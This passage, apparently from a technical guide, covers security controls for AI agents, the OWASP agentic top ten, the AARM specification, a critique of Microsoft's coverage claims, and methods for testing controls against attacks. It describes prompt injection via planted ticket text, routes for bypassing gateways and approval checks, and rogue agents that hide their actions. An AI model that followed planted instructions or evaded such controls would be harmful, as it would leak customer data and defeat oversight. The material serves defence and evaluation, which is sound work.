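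A gateway normally lacks the user's request, but a company that controls the code can supply it. Errico suggests that the harness send the original request to the gateway when a session begins. The support agent's harness could include the assigned ticket's number, and a gateway rule could then compare each lookup with that ticket.

Having the harness supply the ticket number makes the gateway's rule more precise but also makes it depend on the harness. If malicious code in the harness supplied a false ticket number, the gateway would apply its rule to the wrong ticket. Fixed limits at the gateway, such as one customer record per lookup, don't have this weakness.

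### A coding agent on a developer's laptop

A coding agent mostly edits local files and runs local commands, so little of its activity passes through a tool gateway. A model gateway fits better because the agent still has to call its model over the network. LiteLLM lists a guardrail from Gray Swan that can monitor or block policy violations and prompt injection in traffic from Claude Code. The guardrail works on prompts and replies, so it may catch a dangerous command that the model proposes, but it can't observe what an approved command does. The company deploying the agent also has to keep the model provider's key in the gateway, or the agent could call the model directly.

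Hooks can check each file edit and command before it happens. The Claude Agent SDK loads hooks from settings files by default, but an application can choose which of those files to use. If it leaves out the file containing the company's hooks, those checks don't run. If developers can edit the file, the hooks protect better against an agent's mistakes than against a developer who wants to bypass them.

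Some coding agents offer less control over individual subagents. Deep Agents Code, LangChain's terminal coding agent, lets developers define subagents in files. Those files can't currently set a subagent's middleware or approval rules, so a company couldn't use them to put stricter checks on one risky subagent.

Kernel rules would cover the commands themselves, but Errico's kernel design relies on eBPF, a Linux feature. Errico notes that Windows machines need the Windows Subsystem for Linux to use it. On a Mac, the company would need a Linux virtual machine.

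Running the whole agent in a virtual machine or remote Linux environment would solve several of these problems. The company would control the machine and its network, and the agent would no longer have access to everything on the developer's laptop. But developers would have to give the agent access to each repository and service it needs, which would sometimes slow them down.

### An agent that the vendor hosts

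Services such as ChatGPT, Claude.ai and Microsoft Copilot run on the vendor's machines, so the customer can't change the agent's code, install kernel rules or redirect all its traffic. In Errico's design for this case, the vendor sends each proposed action to a policy service that the customer controls and waits for a decision.

Errico sets five requirements for such a hook:

- It must run before the action has any effect.
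- The vendor must be able to carry out every verdict, including changing the action or asking a person.
- The hook must supply at least the tool, operation, parameters, user and session.
- The customer must be able to export a record of each action.
- The customer must be able to choose that actions are denied if the policy service doesn't answer in time.

Even if a vendor meets all five, the customer still has to trust the vendor to call the hook for every action. With only the minimum information, the customer could ban a tool or a recipient but could not check whether an email fits the conversation.

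Errico proposes these hooks but names no vendor that meets all the requirements. According to Errico, one reason for slow progress is that vendors have little incentive to build hooks until customers demand them, and customers have lacked a standard to refer to.

Some existing products offer part of what Errico describes. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* describes checks on prompts, tool calls and model outputs, which customers can set up without changing their agents' code. The checks can block a request, mask sensitive data or run the customer's own Python code. But Agent Studio is a platform for building agents, so it is closer to AWS's AgentCore than to a finished assistant such as ChatGPT.

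LiteLLM documents a connection to Microsoft Agent 365. The customer's gateway sends each MCP tool call to Agent 365, and Microsoft Defender allows or blocks the call and records it under the user's name. This is the reverse of Errico's design, because the vendor makes the decision and the customer's gateway enforces it. It can't screen calls that a hosted agent makes outside that gateway. Anthropic's auto mode screens actions inside its own product, but it uses Anthropic's classifier, whereas Errico's hook would apply the customer's policy.

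A customer should therefore not assume that an enterprise contract includes a blocking hook. A feature that exports logs after the event would meet only one of the five requirements. Before signing, the customer can ask the vendor to demonstrate blocking a forbidden action, first with the customer's policy service running and then with it switched off.

If the vendor offers no suitable hook, the customer can still control its own tools. Suppose the company replaced its support agent with a hosted one that reached the customer database through the company's MCP server. A gateway in front of that server could limit each lookup to one record, whatever the vendor's code did. But if the hosted agent sent email through the vendor's own connector, the company could not check the recipient. It could withhold that connector and provide its own email tool behind the gateway.

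### A layered arrangement for the support agent

The company in this example runs its support agent on a Linux server it controls, so it can use all the layers. The following arrangement adds a guard model, a network block and a sandbox for scripts to Errico's recommendation for self-hosted agents.

| Layer | What it does for the support agent | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Screens incoming tickets and outgoing replies | Can recognise suspicious or harmful wording that the rules don't cover |
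| In-process check | Limits each lookup to the customer who opened the ticket, and sends data only to the address on that customer's record | Uses the ticket and the conversation to decide |
| Tool gateway | Holds the database and email keys, limits each lookup to one record, and keeps its own log | Still applies its limits if the in-process check fails |
| Network block | Allows connections only to the company's gateways | Stops scripts from sending data directly to an outsider |
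| Script sandbox | Keeps the harness's files and credentials away from scripts | Stops scripts from changing the checks or borrowing the agent's access |
| Kernel rules | Restrict which files and programs the scripts can use | Cover operations that happen after a script has started |

Suppose a ticket contains a planted instruction to email other customers' data to an outside address, and the guard model misses it. The agent's model requests another customer's record, and the in-process check blocks the request because that customer did not open the ticket. If the model tried a script instead, the script would fail because it has no database key and no route to an outside server.

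If a bug disables the in-process check, the gateway still limits the agent to one record per lookup, but the agent could leak data one record at a time. Enforcing the recipient rule at the gateway as well would prevent this, if the gateway can look up the address on the customer's record. The company could also use the gateway's session history to limit the number of lookups.

Errico suggests using one policy engine for all layers to keep the rules consistent. This is practical for the in-process check and the gateway, which both handle tool calls. The kernel rules have to be written separately because they apply to files, programs and connections, not to customers and email recipients. When the company adds a new place to store customer data, someone has to update both sets of rules.

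The arrangement also needs a way to allow legitimate exceptions. If a customer asks the company to send an invoice to an accountant, the in-process check can pause the email and show an employee the ticket and the recipient. If the employee approves, the gateway must also accept that approval, or its copy of the recipient rule will still block the email. But the gateway can't rely on the harness to report approvals, because a compromised harness could forge one. The company should have the approval service notify the gateway directly and tie each approval to one recipient and one message.

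## What does a claim to cover an attack class establish?

Vendors often list the attack classes a product covers. Microsoft introduced the Agent Governance Toolkit as the "first toolkit to address all 10 OWASP agentic AI risks". Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* makes a similar claim for the security company's products, then gives examples for four of the ten risks. Such claims may mean only that a product has some feature related to each risk. A company could buy one of these products for its support agent and still lose customer data through an attack in a class the vendor lists as covered.

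### The OWASP list

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes top-ten lists of software risks. OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), explains the ten categories mostly through real incidents.

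| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent, for example to leak data |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads, such as a tool |
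| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Text in ordinary language leads the agent to run harmful code |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False information changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems and does more damage as it goes |
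| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent hides what it is doing or acts on its own initiative |

OWASP describes the list as "a clear starting point" for reducing the risks of agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also want it to give the field a shared vocabulary. They announced a programme to recognise and certify organisations that put the list into practice, but the announcement includes no test that a product must pass to count as covering a category.

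Such a test would be hard to write because each category contains many different attacks and the categories overlap. The planted instruction in the support agent's ticket is a goal hijack, and the resulting email is tool misuse. Palo Alto Networks uses a very similar example for ASI02, in which an attacker tricks an invoice-processing agent into emailing sensitive documents to outsiders. A product that blocked the email could fairly claim to have stopped a case of tool misuse, but it would not have stopped the goal hijack.

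### Four meanings of "covers"

A vendor's claim that its product covers tool misuse by the support agent might mean only that a relevant component exists, such as a policy engine that can restrict email. Documentation or source code is enough to establish that, but it doesn't show that anyone has switched the component on or written a rule for it.

The vendor might also mean that the harmful action reaches the component. Establishing this requires a list of the routes by which the agent can act, and a test with an independent record of what happened, as in guardscope. If one of the agent's scripts can send data over its own connection, the email rule has no effect on that route. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of safety in tool calls, also found that models attempted forbidden calls at the same rate with or without enforcement, so a company should not expect enforcement to discourage attempts.

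A component that receives the action still has to make the right decision. Testing this requires a set of harmful and legitimate actions with known correct answers, preferably actions that the rule writers have not seen. The results should include both the harmful actions it allowed and the legitimate ones it blocked. A rule that blocked every email would stop every leak by email, but it would also stop the support agent from answering customers.

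The most demanding claim is that the decision remains correct when an attacker knows about the control and adapts. An attacker might reword the ticket to get past a guard model, or look for a harmful action that a deterministic rule permits. To support this claim, the vendor needs results from adaptive attacks, the number of attempts, and a description of what the attacker knew about the defence.

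Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish another. CaMeL performed well in security tests, but a company that ran it around only one of its agents would leave the rest unprotected. The kernel can observe nearly every action an agent takes and still apply a rule that permits one it should block.

### How the toolkit scores ten out of ten

On its comparison page, Microsoft gives the Agent Governance Toolkit 10 out of 10 on the OWASP list. It gives NeMo Guardrails about 2, Guardrails AI and the model gateway Portkey about 1 each, and LiteLLM about 0.

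Two footnotes show that Microsoft scored its rivals by a much stricter standard than its own toolkit. A rival gets credit for a category only if it addresses the root cause of the risk, not for partial or indirect help. The toolkit's score of 10 means that "mitigation components exist for each risk category", which is the weakest of the four claims.

Microsoft doesn't apply the harder standard consistently either. In its category-by-category table, Portkey has two partial marks and no full ones but a total of about 1, while LiteLLM has three partial marks and a total of about 0. For ASI09, Microsoft gives LiteLLM's logging a partial mark and the toolkit's audit trails a full one. Microsoft calls the rivals' scores approximate because the rivals had not published their own mappings to the list.

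The category names are also a problem. Of the ten on Microsoft's page, three match OWASP's exactly, three differ only slightly, and four describe different risks.

| Number | OWASP's name | Name on Microsoft's page | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | Excessive Capabilities | Removing unnecessary tools is enough, although an agent can misuse a tool it needs |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Uncontrolled Code Execution | Supply-chain attacks disappear from the list |
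| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Insecure Output Handling | Checking outputs becomes a category of its own |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Human-Agent Trust Deficit | Too much trust becomes too little trust |

The change to ASI09 turns a problem of trusting an agent too much into one of trusting it too little. OWASP's category is about an employee believing an agent's false explanation and approving a harmful action. Audit trails may reassure people who trust an agent too little, but they don't prevent that.

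A table that omits one of OWASP's ten categories can't support a claim to cover all ten, though the missing supply-chain category may be a documentation error. Microsoft's threat model lists features for this risk, including signed software and records of where models, data and packages came from, and refers readers to a separate document for the current OWASP mapping.

Under output handling, the comparison page also credits the toolkit with policies that validate all outputs. But *Securing MCP*, a Microsoft post from April 2026, explains that the toolkit governs an agent's actions and does not filter the model's output. Microsoft recommends a different product for output filtering.

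### Known gaps inside the covered categories

Microsoft lists the toolkit's limits, and the footnote that defines the 10 out of 10 refers readers to that list. Several of the limits fall within categories that Microsoft counts as covered.

For goal hijack, Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning. The toolkit can still refuse a forbidden tool call that results from the injection. This protection is useful, but it is narrower than blocking "unauthorized goal changes", as the comparison page describes it. A policy engine that checks tool calls can only block actions, and a hijacked agent may still be able to do harm through permitted actions.

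Microsoft itself gives an example of the gap in coverage of tool misuse. If policy permits an agent both to read a database and to post on Slack, the agent can post the customer list in a public channel. The later option to check actions against a declared plan helps only if the plan is sound.

The toolkit's coverage of identity and privilege abuse also has a gap, because it doesn't track or revoke the credentials an agent keeps between tasks. An agent might receive an email token for one task and still hold it during the next, unrelated task. An attacker who compromised the agent during the second task would then gain access to email. Microsoft suggests short-lived credentials from a separate secret manager, so the protection would come from outside the toolkit.

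The comparison page lists integrity checks on stored memories as the toolkit's defense against memory and context poisoning. These checks could detect that someone had altered an entry, but not that the entry was false when the agent saved it. The toolkit also doesn't check where retrieved documents came from, how current they are, or whether the agent should have access to them. The threat model lists unsafe decisions by people under time pressure as a remaining risk, which is close to OWASP's actual description of ASI09.

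The toolkit's score would fall if Microsoft judged it by the root-cause standard it applies to rivals. How far is a matter of judgement, but the claim to cover goal hijack would be hard to defend, since the root cause of goal hijack is that the model follows the planted instruction.

Microsoft rated the toolkit as covering this kind of injection on OWASP's agentic top ten, but as only partly covering it on OWASP's top ten for MCP. In April, it rated the toolkit as fully covering seven of the MCP risks and partly covering three. One of the three was "intent flow subversion", for which Microsoft planned better detection of instructions that alter an agent's reasoning partway through a task.

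Microsoft's post for .NET developers, *Governing MCP Tool Calls in .NET with the Agent Governance Toolkit*, lists controls for all ten MCP risks, including the three that the other post rates as only partly covered. The two posts don't strictly conflict, because the .NET post offers its controls as examples that can help, but comparing them shows how easily a table of components can look like complete coverage.

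The .NET post also demonstrates one component, a scanner, on a poisoned tool description. The scanner gives the description a risk score of 85 out of 100 after recognising common injection phrases and a tool name that closely resembles a familiar one. This shows that the scanner catches an example its makers chose, but not whether it would catch a description that an attacker had written to avoid those phrases.

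Microsoft claims in the project's introduction to cover all ten risks "with 13,000+ tests". A software test checks that code behaves as its developers intended. Thousands of passing tests are a good sign of careful engineering, but many could check ordinary functions, such as whether a policy file loads. A buyer would need to know how many of the tests run an attack from each category, and who designed the attacks.

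### Where 26.67% and 0.00% come from

In the same introduction, Microsoft reports a 26.67% violation rate with safety rules in a prompt and 0.00% with the toolkit. The 26.67% figure also appears in *Securing MCP*, where Microsoft concludes from its internal test that more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded.

Microsoft's *Benchmark*, the description that accompanies the test in the project's repository, gives more detail. The 60 prompts fall into four groups of 15:

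- direct requests for destructive actions, such as deleting data
- attempts to override the agent's instructions
- false claims of authority or urgency
- legitimate requests, such as reading a file

Twelve of the 45 adversarial prompts (26.67%) got past the prompt-only baseline. None got past the rule-based control, and neither approach blocked a legitimate request.

The baseline, however, appears to be code that imitates a language model's mistakes. According to its description, it "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt" and is set to catch about 80% of direct violations and about 30% of attempts to override its instructions. It also took an average of 0.02 milliseconds to respond, while a call to a real model takes thousands of times longer. The 26.67% therefore doesn't appear to be evidence that any real model broke a rule.

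The numbers are also not quite consistent. Missing 20% of 15 direct requests and 70% of 15 override attempts would produce 13 or 14 violations, already more than the 12 reported for all three adversarial groups.

The 0.00% has a different weakness. The rule-based control permits read-only database queries and lets the agent read files only in one folder. The legitimate prompts ask for read-only queries, file reads and directory listings, while the prohibited actions mostly delete or change data or run system commands. The rules therefore separate the legitimate prompts from the adversarial ones almost exactly. Whether Microsoft wrote the rules before or after the prompts, the test mainly confirms that the engine denies what its rules prohibit.

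This property has some value, but it follows from how deterministic rules work, so testing 60 prompts adds little evidence for it. Even in a realistic test, zero failures in 45 attempts would be compatible with a true failure rate of several per cent.

The prompts also leave out the difficult cases. *Securing MCP* describes them as mapped to the OWASP agentic list, but none of the four groups covers messages between agents, poisoned memory or a compromised supplier. The adversarial groups contain only direct requests to the agent, whereas the support agent's attacker writes to it through a ticket. No group covers harmful combinations of permitted actions either. For example, a read-only rule would allow the agent to query every customer's record, and if it could also send email, it could leak those records without breaking any rule in the benchmark.

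The figures seem to have come from an earlier project. *Benchmark* presents the test as a demonstration of the central idea of *Agent Control Plane*, a separately published package whose description includes the same 0% and 26.67%. The results may therefore describe a simpler control than the toolkit Microsoft now distributes. A fair repetition would test both approaches with a real model and have different groups write the rules and the attacks.

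### AARM's requirements and tests

Errico's AARM specification, published in February 2026, sets a more demanding standard for stating what a product does. It lists nine requirements and a procedure for checking each one. A product must meet R1 to R6 to call itself "AARM-compliant", while R7 to R9 are recommendations for a higher level.

| Requirement | How Errico would check it |
|---|---|
| R1 Intercept actions before they run | Submit a forbidden action, confirm that it has no effect, and find the record of the denial |
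| R2 Accumulate session context | Run several actions and confirm that the policy engine receives the earlier ones |
| R3 Check both policy and the user's intent | Try each type of rule, including a case with ambiguous context |
| R4 Support five decisions | Trigger allow, deny, modify, step up and defer, and check the effect of each |
| R5 Produce signed records | Confirm that every required field is present and that the signature is valid |
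| R6 Tie actions to identities | Submit actions from different users and sessions, and check who the records name |
| R7 Track drift from the request | Run a sequence that gradually departs from the request, and look for a warning or pause |
| R8 Export records to security tools | Confirm that events arrive in the correct format |
| R9 Issue minimal credentials | Request a read operation and confirm that the credential can't write |

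These requirements would expose weaknesses that a list of components doesn't show. R5 requires a record of each action's outcome, but as of Microsoft's list of limitations, the toolkit recorded only whether policy allowed the attempt. R3 requires the system to defer an action if a rule depends on missing context, but the toolkit's older engine treated such a rule as not matching. R2 requires unclassified data to receive the highest sensitivity level, so a forgotten label makes the system stricter, whereas in FIDES it makes the system less strict.

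The specification is inconsistent about whether SDKs may fail open. R1 forbids any fail-open mode that bypasses policy evaluation, but Errico's description of SDKs says they can fail open or closed and only recommends failing closed. A vendor that followed the description could build a product that violates R1.

R7 is the most ambitious requirement and probably the least dependable. It measures the distance in meaning between the user's original request $r_0$ and the agent's current action $a_n$:

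$$d(r_0, a_n) = 1 - \cos\big(e(r_0), e(a_n)\big)$$

Here $e$ turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. If the distance grows too large, the system pauses the action or asks someone to review it. This could catch the intent drift in Errico's example of the client meeting. But the support agent's task is to answer customers by email, and a leak is also an email about a customer, so the distance might be as small for the leak as for a proper reply. Errico sets no universal threshold and tells each company to calibrate its own on harmless and malicious sequences.

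AARM's tests check that components exist, work together and make the intended decisions in a few prepared cases. However, the test for R1 uses a forbidden action that reaches the control, and doesn't check whether actions can bypass it. Errico accepts that an SDK alone may be enough for compliance, but warns that an SDK doesn't cover tools that run through code it isn't connected to. A compliant product could therefore leave the support agent's scripts unchecked. None of the nine tests involves an adaptive attacker.

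Who runs the tests also matters. Errico mentions certification only as a possible future programme for vendors that provide governance hooks. Unless a vendor names an outside assessor, a buyer should treat "AARM-compliant" as the vendor's own assessment and ask to see the tests repeated.

Microsoft makes this distinction for a different standard, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) — Alignment Assessment* (2026) describes the mapping as an internal self-assessment, not a certification or outside audit. That description would also fit the claim of 10 out of 10.

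In September, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard together with a new top ten for LLM applications. The standard's name is easy to confuse with Microsoft's Agent Control Specification. A vendor that claims to meet a standard for agent control should say which document it means and which version it tested against.

### What each approach can do about each category

A single "covered" mark doesn't show whether a control stops an attack or only makes it less harmful, so the ratings below use four levels. "Prevents" means the control can stop the harmful effect. "Limits damage" means an attacker may still achieve something. "Detects" means the control may recognise the attack, allowing a proxy or in-process layer to block it, but may also miss it.

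The proxy here is a tool gateway that applies deterministic rules and holds the real keys. The in-process layer also applies deterministic rules and can read the conversation and earlier actions. The ratings assume that the action reaches the control and that someone has written suitable rules. The ratings are judgements based on how the controls work and how they performed in tests, not measurements.

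| Attack class | Proxy | In-process layer | Model-level guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack, including direct and indirect prompt injection | Limits damage: refuses forbidden calls, whatever prompted them | Limits damage: can also compare a call with the assigned ticket | Detects: may recognise or ignore the planted instruction |
| ASI02 Tool misuse, including data leakage through permitted actions | Limits damage: caps what each call can do, such as records per lookup | Prevents: can keep customer data from going to the wrong address | Detects: can judge whether an email fits the ticket |
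| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse, including excessive privilege | Prevents: keeps the keys from the agent and narrows their use | Limits damage: restricts tools, but the program may still hold broad credentials | Does nothing: a model's judgement doesn't change what a credential permits |
| ASI04 Supply chain, including poisoned tool descriptions | Detects: can scan tool descriptions for known patterns | Detects: can do the same, but a malicious package in the process could disable it | Detects: may flag a poisoned description, but not a malicious package |
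| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Limits damage: with a network block, stops code from sending data out directly | Limits damage: can refuse to start a script, but doesn't follow what it does | Detects: may recognise a dangerous command |
| ASI06 Poisoned memory and context | Limits damage: checks later tool calls, but usually not the write to memory | Prevents: can keep outsiders' text out of memory, if the harness submits each write for checking | Detects: may notice a suspicious entry |
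| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Prevents: can reject unauthenticated senders, if the messages pass through it | Prevents: can reject forged messages, but not false ones from a hijacked agent | Detects: may notice odd content, but can't confirm the sender |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | Limits damage: caps the rate of calls | Limits damage: can stop calls to a failing service | Does nothing: judging one action doesn't limit how often agents repeat it |
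| ASI09 Exploitation of human trust | Limits damage: fixed limits still apply after a person approves | Limits damage: can show the approver the actual call | Detects: may flag a misleading explanation |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Limits damage: can cut off the agent's tools | Limits damage: can refuse further calls, unless the agent's code avoids the check | Detects: may notice actions that don't serve the request |

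Even a "prevents" rating usually applies to only part of a category. An in-process rule based on where data came from can keep one customer's record from reaching another person, so it earns that rating for tool misuse. But the rule doesn't stop a reply that gives the right customer false refund terms.

"Limits damage" also covers a wide range. One gateway might let an attacker take one customer record per lookup with no cap on lookups, while another stops the attacker after 20 lookups. Both would have the same rating, although an attacker could eventually take the whole database through the first. A vendor that claims to contain an attack should say how much an attacker can still do.

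Some products reduce one risk by increasing another. When a rule can't settle whether the support agent may send a customer's invoice to an accountant, the usual solution is to ask an employee. This may prevent tool misuse, but it lets the attacker try to deceive the employee, which is the risk in ASI09. Errico cites research in which attackers manipulated the approval prompt so that people saw something different from the action that ran. To address this, AARM's R4 requires the approver to have the full context of the action, which helps only if the employee reads it.

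## How should a coverage claim be tested?

A claim to cover "tool misuse" is too vague for a test to disprove. The company with the support agent could replace it with the narrower claim that someone who can only write tickets can't make the agent send one customer's data to anyone else. A single leaked record would disprove this claim.

The narrower claim already contains part of a threat model, which is a written statement of what the attacker controls, knows and wants. For the support agent, the attacker might control the text of up to 100 tickets a month, know which governance product the company uses, and want customer records. The attacker can't change the model, the harness or the policy files. Narisetty and colleagues observe that disagreements about how well a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model. For example, a vendor may have tested its product against outsiders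 who know nothing about it, while the buyer worries about a former employee who has read the rules.

The threat model should also list which harms count. An attacker who changes the refund terms in a reply hasn't leaked any data, so the company needs a separate claim and separate tests for that harm.

### List the routes and confirm a refusal

The company next lists every path through which the agent can act, including its scripts, its subagents and any tools that run on the model provider's servers. The 15 paths in guardscope are a good starting point. For each path, the company records which control should stop customer data from leaving. A path with no control listed fails the test, even before anyone runs an attack.

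Testers can run the first live test without an attacker. In a copy of the system with invented data, they make the harness try to email a customer's record to an outside mailbox they own. The control should refuse the request and log the denial and the rule behind it, and the mailbox should stay empty. Toyoda and colleagues require a similar refusal before every run. The testers then switch the control off and repeat the request. If the email still doesn't arrive, a broken mail server may have kept the mailbox empty the first time.

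Testers do the same on every other route, including the scripts' own network connections. Repeating one call 50 times adds nothing when the rule is deterministic. Testers learn more from calls on either side of a limit, such as lookups of one record and of two. Testing a guard model requires repeated trials, even on identical text.

### Run attacks and ordinary tasks in pairs

A test should pair every attack with an ordinary task that resembles it. For example, one ticket might contain a planted instruction to send another customer's record to an outside address, while the paired ticket contains a customer's genuine request to send her own invoice to her accountant. A control that blocks both is responding to the outside address rather than detecting the attack. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, also pairs recordings of agents that misbehaved with clean recordings.

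Testers should run each pair with the control on and with it off, because an attack that fails without the control can't show that the control works. In Narisetty and colleagues' Workspace tests, even the undefended agent resisted every attack. They confirmed that the planted text had reached the model and that the agent could achieve three of the six attack goals when asked directly. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) met the same problem with a stronger model in *AutoDojo*, the adaptive test that Hempel and colleagues also used. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time.

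The test should also run the ordinary tasks with an attack present. In Li and colleagues' tests on AgentDyn, a GPT-4o agent behind the classifier PromptGuard 2 completed 60.0% of tasks without an attack but only 20.8% with one. The filter discarded a tool's entire result whenever it detected an injection, so the agent lost information it needed. Someone could therefore stop the support agent from answering customers just by adding suspicious text to tickets.

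Testers should decide how to score the results before they see any. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use MCP servers, scored the same six attacks in two ways. Fixed checks on the execution record gave an average attack success rate of 76.7%, while a language model judge gave 83.3%. Judges can also disagree with each other. Two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the same verdict on 84.2% of a larger set of 1,892 trials. For the support agent, the outside mailbox is better evidence than a model's verdict.

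A coverage test also needs a rule for scoring approval requests. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested one rule engine and four language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions. Some verdicts sent the action to a human reviewer. Counting these as caught rather than missed reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that deferred most. A company that hasn't tested its reviewers should report deferred actions separately.

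### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the agent breaks the rule in none of $n$ trials. If the true violation rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of that clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent trials, no violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
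| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a test records no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. Microsoft's 0.00% came from 45 adversarial prompts, so the exact bound is 6.4% even if the prompts were independent.

Test cases are rarely independent. COPEX's 3,375 trials come from 25 attack types with five variants each, run three times on nine models. The variants change the setting, such as finance or healthcare, but keep the same mechanism, so a control that detects one variant will probably detect the other four. AgentDyn's 560 cases all use one attack template by default.

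A standard correction estimates how many independent trials a set is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of trials per template, and $\rho$ measures how strongly trials from the same template agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). If 60 clean trials come from 12 templates with five variants each and $\rho$ is 0.5, they are equivalent to 20 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from about 5% to about 14%. If $\rho$ is 1, they are equivalent to 12, and the bound is 22%. Writing new templates therefore improves a test more than rewording old ones.

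A low score on a popular attack template may show only that the model was trained on it. Li and colleagues left most newer models out of their main comparison because developers had probably trained those models on the standard AgentDojo attack.

Small samples can also make a control look harmful. COPEX's test of defences ran each combination of attack, model and setting five times. With GPT-5.5, one attack's success rate rose from 20% to 60% when the testers switched on both scanners. That is a change from one success to three, which could easily be due to chance.

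Even many independent trials can bound a guardrail's miss rate only for attacks like those tested. An attacker who finds a gap will keep using it, however rare such attacks were in the test.

### Repeated attempts and false alarms

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of an eventual leak. If each of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

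$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success reaches 63% after 100 attempts. The attacker in the company's threat model could submit that many tickets in a month.

Real attempts aren't independent. From the 4.7% single-attempt rate for Claude Opus 4.5, the formula for independent attempts predicts about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63.0%. Probably some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard, so repeating an attack on the hard ones achieved little. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts. Testers should therefore measure success at the full number of attempts in the threat model, rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

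The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of alerts that are false. Suppose the company's agents make 10,000 calls a day, of which 10 are hostile. A detector with 95% recall catches 9 or 10 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless calls, it raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alerts are real. An employee who spends two minutes on each alert would need more than three and a half hours a day, and would soon expect every alert to be false. If the detector blocks calls automatically, about 100 legitimate actions fail each day.

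On a test set with equal numbers of hostile and harmless calls, 99% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. The buyer needs to know the false-alarm rate on the company's own traffic. Cutting that rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 10 false alarms a day, while perfect recall would catch only one more attack every two days.

### Bring in adaptive testers

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences, including PIGuard, a classifier that filters injected text. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, although they were made without knowledge of which defence was in use.

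A company's own testers should know the policy they are testing, as the attacker does in the protocol that Narisetty and colleagues propose. If the policy is a deterministic rule, knowing it lets testers look for harmful actions that the rule permits, which they would not find by rewording an attack. The protocol also covers attempts to mislead the people who approve actions, since an approval can undo a correct refusal.

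The test also needs an agreed budget of attempts, time and computing, and a report of how the attack success rate rises as testers use more of that budget. Even with equal budgets, adaptive tests differ greatly in strength. Against a filter called DataFilter, the best of four earlier methods succeeded 5.7% of the time, while AutoDojo succeeded 33.4% of the time. A vendor that reports only "adaptive testing" could have used a weak method, so a buyer should prefer results from several methods.

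The testers should not have written the rules, and the product's developers should not see the attacks beforehand. In Yang's study, the rule engine missed 6.1% of harmful actions in a collection that the engine's developers had used to find and fill gaps in the rules, and 52.9% in a separate collection. The separate collection also covered subjects the default rules didn't target, such as cloud credentials, so the difference can't be attributed to tuning alone. But a company's agent is also likely to do things the vendor's rules didn't target.

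Adaptive tests should use the kinds of task the company gives its agent. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the whole task, and 54.2% of the time when the user had left the choice of action to outside content, as a request like "Deal with the morning's tickets" does.

### Break the control on purpose

A control that blocks every attack while it is running may allow everything when it fails. Testers can cause each kind of failure in turn, then request both a forbidden action and an ordinary one.

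| Failure to create | Safe result |
|---|---|
| Start the agent with no policy files | The agent doesn't start, or the control denies every action |
| Disconnect the policy service | The control denies the action and alerts someone |
| Make the policy service very slow | The control denies the action when time runs out |
| Add a tool that no rule mentions | The control denies calls to it and logs its name |
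| Leave out a field that a rule needs | The control denies or holds the action |
| Switch off the guard model | The action waits, or the control denies it |
| Ignore an approval request | The request expires as a denial |
| Change a tool's description after the first scan | The control scans the tool again before its next use |

Testers should add the unregistered tool as a developer would, without telling whoever maintains the policy. If the tool works immediately, the control depends on someone remembering to update the policy.

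Guard models need a separate test of what happens when they fail. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes the rule engine Yang later tested, argues that a guardrail should fail safe when its language model is unavailable, and that existing products largely neglect this. COPEX's scanners instead let content through if they fail. They also scan each tool's description only when the tool registers, so they miss later changes.

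Some failures appear only under load. Errico requires a system to deny a held action when its time runs out, and to deny new actions once too many are waiting. Testers can check this by submitting more ambiguous requests than the limit allows.

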